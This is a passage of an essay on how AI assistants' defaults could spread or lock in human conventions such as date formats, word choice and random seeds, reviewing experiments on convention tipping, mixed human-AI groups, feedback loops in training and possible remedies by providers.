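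An update also reaches only some of the people who exchange dates, because the agent's users write to people who have other assistants or none. If the company changes its format alone, it may only move the incompatibility somewhere else, as a railway at the edge of the South would have done by converting alone. Suppose an American user's colleagues all write the month first, and her assistant starts putting the day first. She had no trouble with dates at work before, but now she has to correct every document the assistant writes.

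Unlike a road, the agent can keep the old convention available for users who can't change. The two colleagues with the old software, for example, can still receive dates in the old format. The agent therefore has little reason to impose a convention in private replies, and in shared work the owners can choose the standard.

The greatest difference is that a company can impose a convention without a committee's agreement. Like the dictator in Farrell and Simcoe's account, it can decide faster than a committee, but it is unclear whose interests it serves. A neutral party can improve on a committee by breaking deadlocks, but the company isn't neutral, because it may profit from the standard it chooses. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility with their rivals even when it would benefit people overall. A company with the most popular assistant might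 therefore favour a format that works well among its own users but badly with other companies' users.

Users also have less recourse than Swedish drivers, who could vote against the politicians responsible for the change. People who dislike an update can usually only complain or stop using the assistant, and stopping is harder if their colleagues use the same one. A default that reaches enough people may be hard to reverse.

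A company could borrow some of the standards bodies' procedures to make up for this. It could publish a proposed change, invite objections from users and from the people they write to, and answer those objections before setting a date. It could also try the new format with volunteers first, as the IETF does with its experimental documents. For many conventions, it could adopt an existing standard instead of inventing one. If it wants a single numeric date format, for example, it can use ISO 8601, which national bodies have debated, approved and corrected, and which many programs already accept.

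## Do people take up the conventions of the AI they work with?

A company can change its users' conventions on purpose, but its agent may also spread conventions that nobody chose. Groups of people settle on shared habits just by dealing with one another, and an agent that takes part may affect which ones they settle on.

### How groups agree without a leader

In each round of an online game in Centola and Baronchelli (2015), *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, two people typed a name for the face in the same photograph without seeing each other's answer. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. They then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to another partner. Nobody knew how many people were playing, and nobody earned anything extra if the whole group agreed.

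These groups were much larger than the networks of four in Hawkins and colleagues' experiment. When anyone could meet anyone, every group of 24 settled on a single name by about round 22, even though the players had proposed more names than there were people. Groups of 48 also agreed, and a group of 96 took about as long as the groups of 24.

When each person could meet only four others, no group agreed on a single name. These groups did better at first, because people who keep meeting the same few partners soon find a name that works with them. But neighbouring clusters then kept different names, and on average only a third of a group used its most popular name.

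People in different countries and companies are more like these sparse groups, which may be one reason several date formats survive. An assistant that works with all of them gives them a common partner.

### How a minority can change a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used the same game to find the critical mass needed to overturn a convention. They put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30 and waited for each group to settle on a name. They then added a committed minority who always used the same alternative name, whatever anyone else did.

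In five groups, committed players made up less than 25% of the players, and on average 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, committed players made up 25–31%, and most of the others switched. One of these five groups had only one more committed player than a matching group that kept its old name.

The researchers explain this with a model in which each player remembers the last M partners and uses the name that most of them used. A memory of about twelve partners predicted 80% of people's choices. In a simplified version, the new name stops spreading when:

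x = C + (1 − C) · f(x)

Here x is the share of the group using the new name, C is the committed share, and f(x) is the chance that most of a player's last twelve partners used it, with ties settled by a coin toss. If C is 20%, about 1.2% of the other players switch at first. They persuade a few more, but the spread stops at about 1.6% of the other players. If C is 25%, about 3.4% switch at first, which is enough to keep persuading others until everyone uses the new name. The threshold is about 24%, close to the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues calculated for large populations.

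The threshold rises with memory. By the same calculation, it is 11% for people who remember three partners and about 31% for people who remember 25. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) found the same pattern in simulations of 10,000 agents, though the increase slowed as memory grew.

The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention can also depend on other features of the group. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, modelled people meeting in groups as well as pairs. A very small minority could then overturn the convention if people rarely changed their views, and its chances depended in a complicated way on the size of the groups. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*,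 simulated committed members who could move around a network. In many versions of the simulation, the new convention always took over eventually, and more movement made this happen sooner.

Centola and colleagues stress that their critical mass of a quarter is a result for one kind of group. Their players earned money for matching and had no attachment to the old name. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review, reports estimates of the critical mass from 3.5% to 40%. It also describes the committed players in the 2018 experiment as bots. If so, programs have overturned a human convention in the laboratory just by repeating the same name.

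### Conventions among language models

Language models can also form conventions without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a similar game with ten letters instead of names. Each copy could see the results of its last five meetings. The study covered four models that are now old, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The copies of each model settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four.

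Copies of Llama 3.1 that had to choose between Q and M initially chose each about half the time. They almost always kept their letter after matching their partner and almost always switched after failing to match. A preference appeared only at the third meeting, among agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This was enough to tip whole groups towards M, although a developer who tested only a single copy's first choice would have found no preference.

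The critical mass varied far more than in the experiment with people. In a group of Llama 3 copies, a committed minority of 2% could overturn the weaker letter, while one group of Llama 2 copies did not switch until the committed share reached 67%. Groups of Llama 3.1 copies abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

These groups contained no people and only one model at a time. In the figure-naming study by Jones and colleagues, copies of GPT-5 agreed with each other, as did people, but mixed pairs did much worse. Larger mixed groups could behave differently, since people in them can also learn from other people, and models from other models.

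### What happens in mixed groups

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 24 with different numbers of AI agents. Everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes. In each of 40 rounds, members worked in random pairs, and each described the tangram in one English sentence. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned more for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many or which ones.

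The table shows how similar the sentences in each group were in the last round. A score of 1 would mean that everyone wrote the same thing.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Final similarity | Change from people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | +8% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 | −23% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 | +4% |

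With three agents, the group agreed slightly better than people did alone, and the agents seemed to move towards the people's descriptions more than the people moved towards theirs. With eight or twelve agents, neither side fully adopted the other's way of describing the figure. With 18, the group agreed well again, but it described the figure the way the agents did. The mostly human group used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the mostly AI group used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1, the use of real-world comparisons fell from 0.80 to 0.05.

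Agents influenced the wording even when they were a minority of the group. Chen and colleagues took the words that appeared in each of the last five rounds and checked who had used them when they were new. They report that when agents made up one-third of the group, they contributed 60.7% of these lasting words, adjusted for the number of agents. On this measure, 50% would mean that an agent had as much influence as a person. The result implies that each agent had about one and a half times the influence of each person, and that agents made roughly 44% of the early uses of those words.

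The researchers also grouped the sentences by the idea behind them and scored the ideas in the same way. When agents made up one-third of the group, their score for ideas was only about 36%, so a person still had more influence on the ideas than an agent did. When agents made up three-quarters, their score was 100%.

### Why the agents had so much influence

The agents were copies of one model, so their first sentences were much more alike than people's. The agents also changed their descriptions less, and in the first 20 rounds they borrowed less from their partners than people did. Someone who met several agents in a row would see much the same description each time, while other people's descriptions varied and kept changing.

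To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues changed the agents' instructions in groups where one-third of the members were agents. They compared the results by dividing the agents' score for ideas by their score for words. This ratio was 0.60 for ordinary agents.

- Agents told to imitate their partners had less influence on the ideas relative to the words (0.34), and the group agreed about as well as with ordinary agents.
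- Agents told to keep their own wording had much more (1.30), but the group agreed 9.6% less than with ordinary agents.
- A smaller model, which was less consistent from round to round, had somewhat less (0.46), and similarity in the group rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

Stubborn agents therefore gained influence over the ideas but made agreement harder. The smaller model's result suggests that consistency matters more than how many agents there are, because eight agents that kept changing their descriptions did not stop 16 people from agreeing.

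In a questionnaire after the game, people said how willing they would be to adopt descriptions they had seen, and guessed which ones came from AI. They were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, and more willing if it was close to what the rest of the group was writing. People in the group with 18 agents did not show this reluctance towards AI, but they agreed with their group's final description less than people in the group with three agents did. They seem to have gone along with the agents because most of their partners were already writing that way.

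### How far to trust the result

Judging by the number of participants, Chen and colleagues ran only one group in each condition. Two groups of people might easily differ by 8% without any agents, so the benefit of having a few agents is uncertain, especially as it rests on just three agents. The fall in agreement when agents made up one-third of the group is better supported. The larger model played in three such groups, with ordinary, imitative and stubborn instructions, and agreement was low in all of them.

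The recovery when agents make up three-quarters of the group is partly due to the number of agent pairs. With 18 agents among 24 members, 55% of all possible pairs consist of two agents, and the agents wrote similar sentences from the start. The group could therefore score well even if its six people agreed with nobody. But the people did move towards the agents' descriptions, and significantly more than the agents moved towards theirs.

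The experiment used a single figure, students at Chinese universities writing in English, and agents from one family of older open models, Qwen2.5-VL. Agreement could well fall and recover at different proportions with other models. Nobody started with an established description, so the experiment shows how agents affect a new convention but not whether they can displace an old one.

A mixed group doesn't always struggle to agree. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, passed statements about whether red meat causes disease through a network of 25 positions. At each step, a person or an AI agent chose the statement they thought their neighbours would accept and rewrote it. After eight steps, opinions varied less in the half-AI network (0.20 on a measure of polarisation) than in the all-human one (0.45). The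 researchers ran each of these networks only once and had asked everyone to look for common ground. Opinions also allow a middle position, whereas a sentence about a rabbit and one about triangles have little in common.

People adopt a machine's way of doing things much more readily when it is plainly better. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), people looked for the most rewarding route through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which few people think of trying. The researchers set up 15 populations of eight players, three of them machines that had found this strategy. Four more generations followed, all human, and each learned from players it chose from the previous generation, whose scores it could see. In nine of these populations, people were still using the strategy at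 the end. In 15 populations without machines, only one person ever discovered it.

That helps an agent with a better convention to offer, provided users can see the benefit. People also moved towards the agents' descriptions of tangrams, though one name for a tangram is no better than another.

### Do people start to talk like chatbots?

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) tested whether people keep using a chatbot's words after a conversation ends. 496 native English speakers played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which used one of two synonyms for various things, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each person.

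While describing the pictures aloud, people used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot and still used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Because the words were assigned at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between people, so it isn't specific to AI. The experiment lasted only one session, so it can't show whether anyone still said "mug" a week later.

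To look for lasting changes, Yakura and colleagues transcribed over 800,000 podcast episodes, screened to exclude scripted speech. They measured ChatGPT's word preferences by asking it to edit human-written texts and checking which words it added. They then estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, using a mix of other words that had followed the same trend before its release and that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids.

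In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with an uncertainty range of 22% to 63%. The rise was smaller in education and business podcasts, and there was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common (13 of them clearly) and eight became less common (two of them clearly).

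*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a similar but less certain pattern in 22 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average after 2022, while their synonyms hardly changed. "Surpass" more than doubled in frequency, but "realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer, and the rise in "delve" was too small to rule out chance.

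Several other explanations are possible. Anderson and colleagues point out that many of these words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT. The models may have picked up a trend that would have continued without them. "Align" may have become more common because people on technology podcasts now talk about aligning AI with human values. Some speakers may also have been reading from notes that a chatbot had written.

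Yakura and colleagues partly address this by accounting for earlier trends, and they found no comparable rise when they repeated the analysis with earlier start dates. ChatGPT therefore probably caused some of the increase, though many speakers may have learned the words from other people or articles rather than directly from a chatbot.

Some of these changes were temporary. "Delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then became rarer than it would have been without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, for example, it was 15% rarer. By then people had begun to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common than they would otherwise have been.

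Synonyms are also an easy case, because a listener understands "mug" as well as "cup". Someone who switches from "25/03" to "03/25" may confuse their colleagues, so they have a good reason not to copy the assistant. These studies show that people can absorb an AI system's habits without noticing, but they show this only for habits that are easy to change.

### One agent with millions of users

Copies of a widely used agent could have the same effect as a committed minority, even if nobody intends it. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which tested it. The committed players in the naming game won through consistency alone, and copies of an agent tend to make the same choices in every office without any contact, because they share a starting point.

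The simplified model shows how this might work. Suppose everyone in an office writes dates with the day first, but an assistant always puts the month first. C is now the share of each person's exchanges that are with the assistant. If people gave the assistant's dates as much weight as a colleague's, the equation would be the same, and the office would switch once the assistant accounted for more than about 24% of exchanges. A single assistant could change the convention in thousands of offices at once, while a human minority would need recruits in each one.

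An AI could also influence the conventions of people who never use it. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which one speaker always used the same word. The word spread much further when that speaker was a hub with many connections rather than an ordinary member, and it reached people who had no direct contact with the hub.

The effect is probably weaker in practice. People in the naming game lost money whenever they failed to match, but an assistant can usually read either date format, so its users lose little by keeping their own. Chen and colleagues' participants were also reluctant to copy descriptions they thought came from AI. Most importantly, an agent that adapts to each user isn't committed to a convention of its own. If it copies the office's date format after the first exchange, it reinforces the existing convention.

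An assistant can't adapt to a team's convention if the team doesn't have one yet. If a thousand new teams ask the same assistant how to name their files, and it makes the same suggestion each time, they may end up with the same convention without meeting. This might well help them, since they could exchange files more easily. But the suggestion could come from a quirk of the model, like Llama 3.1's preference for M, and each team would see only ordinary advice.

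Developers could look for such quirks by running many copies together, as Flint Ashery and colleagues did, and by comparing the names that teams choose with and without the assistant. If they found one, they could change the model's suggestions, just as newer versions of ChatGPT use "delve" less. That would help teams that ask later, but earlier teams would already have files, programs and habits built around the old names.

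## Can defaults set by AI lock a convention in?

A team that has built its files and programs around names an assistant suggested may keep those names for years, which isn't a problem if the names suit the team. A convention is locked in when it persists because no one gains by changing alone, even though most of its users would be better off with another. A default is what the agent does when the user has expressed no choice. Defaults could cause lock-in by bringing many people onto one convention before they find out that another would have been better.

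### Popularity, inertia and lock-in

A convention that nearly everyone follows is not necessarily locked in. Programmers often set a random seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers, so that others can repeat their results. Almost any number will do, but many people choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, counted the seeds in code submitted to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 91.9% by May 2026.

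AI probably caused much of this rise. The share grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release and by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. (Burtch's text gives the later rate as 0.92, but in the regression 0.92 is the increase in the monthly rate.) After controlling for contestant and contest, code whose comments looked entirely AI-written was 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than code whose comments looked entirely human-written.

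But anyone who prefers 7 can type it and lose nothing, whatever other programmers do. People would also gain nothing by all switching to 7 together.

People may also stay with something they dislike when they could easily change it alone. A user who finds an assistant's answers too long can ask for shorter ones, whatever other users do. If she never does, the cause is inertia, as it now mostly is with the QWERTY keyboard. Among the ten colleagues who exchange dated messages, however, the first to adopt the better format won't match anyone else.

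| | Would most users gain if everyone changed? | Would one user gain by changing alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 42 | No | No |
| Answers that are too long | Yes | Yes |
| The ten colleagues' old date format | Yes | No |

Only the colleagues' date format is locked in, because they have to agree to change it together. A reminder might be enough to get the user who gets long answers to change her settings.

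### How strong are defaults?

Some of the best measurements of default effects come from 401(k) plans, which Americans use to save for retirement through their employers. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company that began enrolling new employees in its plan automatically in April 1998. Before then, employees had to sign up and choose how much to save and where to invest it. Under the new system, the company put 3% of new employees' pay into a low-risk fund unless they opted out, and they could change the rate or the fund at any time.

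Among employees with 3 to 15 months of service, 86% of those hired under automatic enrollment took part in the company's retirement plan, compared with 37% of those hired the year before. Of the participants hired under automatic enrollment, 76% saved exactly the default 3% of their pay, a rate that only about one in ten of the other participants had chosen. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway but saved at a different rate. They think some people put off the decision and others took the default as advice from the company. Users may take an assistant's choice of format as advice in the same way.

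Later research found a much smaller effect in the long run. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared employees hired in the year before nine companies introduced automatic saving with those hired in the year after, about 118,000 people in all. Some of these companies enrolled people automatically, some raised employees' savings rates every year unless they objected, and some did both. A calculation in the style of the early studies suggests that the policies raised savings by 2.6% of income, but Choi and colleagues put the lasting effect at 0.6%.

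One reason is that people without the default caught up by raising their own savings over time. Many employees with the default also rejected the yearly increases. In a larger sample of 21 companies, only 43% accepted the first increase. Others changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions. When people left, they withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts.

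People are also quicker to leave a demanding default. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a plan that took 12% of income unless employees chose otherwise. After a year, 75% of employees had opted out of that rate.

An employee who chooses late can still have the savings rate they want, since it doesn't depend on what colleagues save. With a shared convention, a late choice may be worth much less. Suppose the ten colleagues are a new team whose assistant uses the old date format by default. As before, a matched exchange is worth 1 point in the old format and 1.5 in the new one. If eight people keep the default, roughly the share who stayed at 3%, each of the other two scores 1.5 a week with the new format and would score 8 with the old one. They switch back, and the team is locked into a format that gives each person 9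 points a week instead of the 13.5 they would get if everyone used the new one. If only five people keep the default, each of them scores 4 with the old format and would score 7.5 with the new one, so they switch and the whole team uses the new format.

### Models trained on text that earlier models shaped

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that AI models and their users can entrench each other's beliefs. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, the models' answers influence people, and developers train new models on what people then write and prefer. Qiu and colleagues call a belief locked in when it is irreversibly entrenched, whether or not one person could gain by dropping it.

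In one mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements with random errors. The AI combines everyone's stated beliefs and announces the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. They mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their beliefs, so they count the same measurements twice and become overconfident. The AI then combines these overconfident beliefs into its next answer, and the cycle repeats.

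The outcome depends on trust. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the borrowed confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The group is certain to settle on a false value if:

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. If both weights are 0.2, the borrowed confidence quadruples on every trip, while the evidence from new measurements grows only at a steady rate. Everyone becomes increasingly certain of an early estimate, including its errors, and later measurements barely change it. Below the threshold, new measurements outweigh the borrowed confidence, and beliefs approach the truth.

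This threshold may be harder to pass than it looks because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people usually give each member of a larger group less weight. If the AI divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, the formula would reduce to λ₂ > 1, and people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and other sources of knowledge outside the loop.

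People can be wrong about which date order others use, even though no order is itself true or false. A false belief of this kind can become true because people act on it. If an assistant overstated how many people put the month first, and its users switched to match, the next model would learn from the dates they wrote.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents that held opinions on subjects such as population decline. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, ran all the agents and also played an expert who summarised the group's opinions and reported them back. On all four subjects, the group ended up near one extreme. But the researchers told the agents how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence, so the result may not apply to people.

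Evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. The moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages to GPT-4 became less varied over the year, while those in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo became more varied. After each of three model updates, the trend in variety turned downward, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

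Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and can't yet explain the drops. People's messages to a chatbot also depend on what they use it for, so the variety of messages can fall without anyone changing their mind. The spread of 42 as a random seed is closer to the spread of a convention. Programmers favoured the number before ChatGPT, and it will appear even more often in the recent code used to train models. Nobody has tested how much of the rise comes from this feedback loop.

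### The cost of serving more than one convention

*Default Lock-In*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that AI writing tools favour Western conventions mainly for economic reasons. Some regions have far more computing power than others. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of risks from language models, cites an estimate that Africa has less than 1% of the world's computing power for AI. According to *Default Lock-In*, this disparity makes a model with Western defaults the cheapest choice for both its suppliers and its users, and better data and training methods would not be enough to change that.

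Suppose supporting a group's convention costs a provider $1 million and earns it an extra 10 cents for each member of the group. The provider will then support only groups of more than 10 million people. Smaller groups have to use the majority's default, however much they would gain from their own.

Some evidence fits this account. Neuroscience News' *AI Writing Tools May Erase Cultural Nuances* describes a Cornell University study comparing Indian and American users of AI writing suggestions. The Indian users accepted more suggestions but often had to correct them, so their productivity rose less. But Western training data would produce the same result, so the study doesn't show that cost is the underlying cause.

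The effort of supporting alternatives also explains some conventions better than others. A company needs text, testing and training to support another language, but it can add another date order with a line of instructions. Miao and colleagues, for example, got models to use the right units much more often just by changing the prompt.

The danger of lock-in is therefore greater for languages. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper on the Hakka language and culture, proposes that people who can and want to use a minority language will switch to a dominant one more often if AI works worse in their own. They may do this even if they feel as attached to their culture as before. If they then write less in the minority language, later models will have less of it to learn from. Each speaker could gain by switching even if most would prefer that everyone kept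 using the language, and after the switch, nobody would gain by going back alone. The paper presents the switching as a hypothesis and leaves the size of the effect open.

### Users' habits

An AI assistant chooses whatever its users don't specify. Burtch thinks this explains which parts of the Kaggle code became more alike. Similarity increased most in variable names and in the commands for loading data and drawing graphs, which people seldom mention in a prompt. It did not increase in the commands that call machine-learning algorithms. People who had competed before ChatGPT's release also began to write more similar code, so newcomers can't account for the whole change.

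Defaults may influence some users more than others. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that students who already enjoyed writing tend to add their own thinking to AI text, while those who struggled are more likely to use it unchanged. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, automatic enrolment likewise most affected the groups that had joined least often, such as younger and lower-paid employees.

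It's unclear how many of these habits would survive without the assistant. Someone whose code now always contains 42 may just be accepting what the assistant writes. A person can drop a habit alone, so a habit isn't lock-in. But habits make switching harder, so a group needs a larger benefit to make changing together worthwhile.

### Dependence on a few providers

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. A month later, PPC Land reported that Alphabet had announced the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Many people probably use both, but either company could change how a very large number of documents are written by changing one default.

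Users can switch providers, but they may have to teach the new assistant their date order, file names and style again. The new assistant may also have the same defaults as the old one. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, people's writing becomes more alike even when they use models from different companies.

A provider's defaults may change even for users who stay with it. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, it moved existing conversations to newer models, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A provider can therefore end a convention that its users would like to keep.

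### Is AI making people more alike?

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that AI is narrowing how people write, see the world and reason. Language models learn to reproduce the most common patterns in their training text, and further training on people's ratings makes their output even less varied. When models polish people's posts, articles and essays, the texts become more alike in complexity, and it gets harder to infer an author's age, gender or politics from them. In experiments on creativity, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but different people's ideas were more alike.

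This can do harm even if every text reads better. For example, people at risk of Alzheimer's disease may repeat themselves or leave out words such as "the", and an assistant that corrects these mistakes could hide an early warning. Sourati and colleagues also cite research in which groups of people who reasoned differently solved problems better than groups of the most able individuals.

Burtch replies that people can write more alike without thinking more alike, and that most studies don't separate the two. The Kaggle study does, using 61,565 entries to 285 contests. It measured how much entries to the same contest differed in their literal code and, using a model trained to find code that does similar things, in their purpose and approach. On the estimated trend, the average difference in literal code fell by a little under a tenth from ChatGPT's release to mid-2026, while approach showed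 no clear change.

This result may not hold for routine work, because contests reward people for trying something different. Approaches were also slightly more similar in contests with a larger share of AI-written code, though this link was about half as strong as the one for literal code. For most conventions, the literal form matters more than the approach, and the literal form did converge.

Convergence of that kind can be useful. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that too much diversity makes it harder to coordinate, and that a standard language can reduce prejudice against people who speak other dialects. If assistants led every office to write dates in the same order, fewer people would misread them.

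There are also practical reasons to doubt that AI defaults will last. A model that puts the month first in dates will put the day first if the user asks, and with a saved setting the user has to ask only once. Models are better at following a stated convention than at reproducing a community's variety. Sourati and colleagues say models fail to reproduce that variety even when told to write as different people. Developers also change defaults often. Between January and May 2026, OpenAI recorded five changes to the style of ChatGPT's Instant models, which answer without long reasoning.

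But these points mostly show that one user can abandon a default on their own, which isn't enough if the convention depends on other people. Someone who sets their assistant to write dates with the day first still has to write to colleagues who read the month first. And new models don't always bring new conventions. Among Kaggle code that sets a random seed, the share using 42 more than doubled while developers replaced their models many times.

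### What evidence would settle the question?

None of these studies found a convention set by AI that meets both conditions for lock-in. To look for one, researchers could give new teams an assistant that suggests one of two file-naming systems, chosen at random for each team. After six months, they could offer to convert files to the other system, with no work for the team. In some teams, each member would decide only for their own files. In others, the whole team would switch if most members agreed.

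| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Few people accept either offer | The convention suits its users |
| Many people switch alone | Inertia |
| Few people switch alone, but most teams switch together | Lock-in |

Researchers would also need to learn what happens when an assistant stops using a convention. The decline of "delve" suggests that people can lose a habit they picked up from AI. Sourati and colleagues note that nobody has followed users long enough to know whether the effects on memory and reasoning are reversible.

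Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials with their own users, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers. The training loop needs a separate test. A developer could train two small models, one without any text written since 2022, and compare how often each chooses a convention such as 42.

### What do OpenAI's rules say about defaults?

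OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the defaults "overridable starting points" and says some are easier to override than others. The model can adjust its tone or style to suit the user without an explicit request, but it should depart from defaults about truthfulness and objectivity only if the user explicitly asks.

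Date order seems to belong with style, so a user who writes "25/03" should get day-first dates in return.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives companies that build products on its models more authority than the people who use those products. If a company tells the model to put the month first in dates and a user asks for the day first, the model should follow the company. Some users therefore can't opt out of a default. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI says they don't yet fully follow it.

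ChatGPT users can choose a basic style in settings and adjust details such as warmth and emoji use. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, they have also been able to change an existing project's memory setting since August 2026. With project-only memory, ChatGPT draws on conversations within the project and ignores those outside it. A freelancer could use this to keep a British client's date order out of an American client's documents. Shared projects always work this way, so what ChatGPT learns from a member's private chats doesn't affect the team's work.

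OpenAI announces these settings without reporting how many people change them. The savings plans suggest that people are more likely to change a default the more it bothers them. About three-quarters of participants kept the 3% rate, while about three-quarters of employees switched away from the 12% rate. Most users probably find an unfamiliar date order a small nuisance, more like the 3% rate than the 12% one.

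### Which remedies would help?

An assistant could ask about important conventions at first use, so that nobody ends up with a date order by doing nothing. But a long questionnaire would annoy people before they got any help, and a pre-selected answer would act as a default again. The assistant should ask only about conventions that come up often and that it can't learn from the user's own writing. If a team shares documents, the assistant should ask the team as a whole, because members answering separately could leave it with two formats.

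Providers could also make settings easier to see. In the plans that Choi and colleagues studied, 43% of employees accepted the first yearly increase, compared with 63% in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. The researchers suggest that the employees they studied may have been more aware of the date. An assistant could list the conventions it uses on one page, including any it has inferred, and let the user correct them there.

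Users should be able to take that page to another provider. Choi and colleagues similarly suggest that an employee's savings rate carry over automatically to their next job. Portable settings would make people less dependent on one company, but they would do little for someone whose colleagues all follow another convention.

Developers who run many copies of a model to see which conventions it favours should publish the results. Burtch points out that people usually check AI suggestions by whether each one is good for the person who receives it. A suggestion of the number 42 would pass such a check every time, and any harm would appear only when many people made the same choice. In Kaggle contests with more similar code, scores dropped more when the organisers scored entries on hidden data, though this doesn't prove that the similarity caused the larger drop.

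OpenAI publishes tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec, but these tests could miss a convention that the Spec doesn't mention. Counting a model's choices would reveal such a convention, although people would still have to judge whether it was harmful.

Companies could also give notice before they change a default. OpenAI gave users 90 days' notice before removing its o3 model from ChatGPT and 30 days before removing GPT-4.5, but it usually announces style changes as they take effect. It publishes each new version of the Model Spec, though it said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not write a blog post about every update. A change of tone needs little warning, but a new date order could break other people's software that reads the dates.

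Advance notice can also help people escape lock-in, because users can all switch to a better format on the announced day, as Swedish drivers did when they switched sides of the road. The people users write to might still need the old format, so the provider should keep it available.

Those people may never have used the assistant, and the same is true of people who speak a language it handles badly. OpenAI accepts comments on the Model Spec from anyone and gathers public opinion through a process it calls collective alignment, but its staff approve the final text. Consulting the public about every default would take a lot of time for little benefit. Consultation is more worthwhile for defaults that affect many outsiders and would be hard to reverse. For those, a company could answer objections before it decides, as standards bodies do.

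Consultation won't help a small language much if the main obstacle is cost. *Default Lock-In* proposes giving countries their own computing infrastructure and taking cost into account when evaluating models. These measures would be excessive for a date order, but speakers of a small language may not get a model that works well for them unless someone other than a large provider pays for it.
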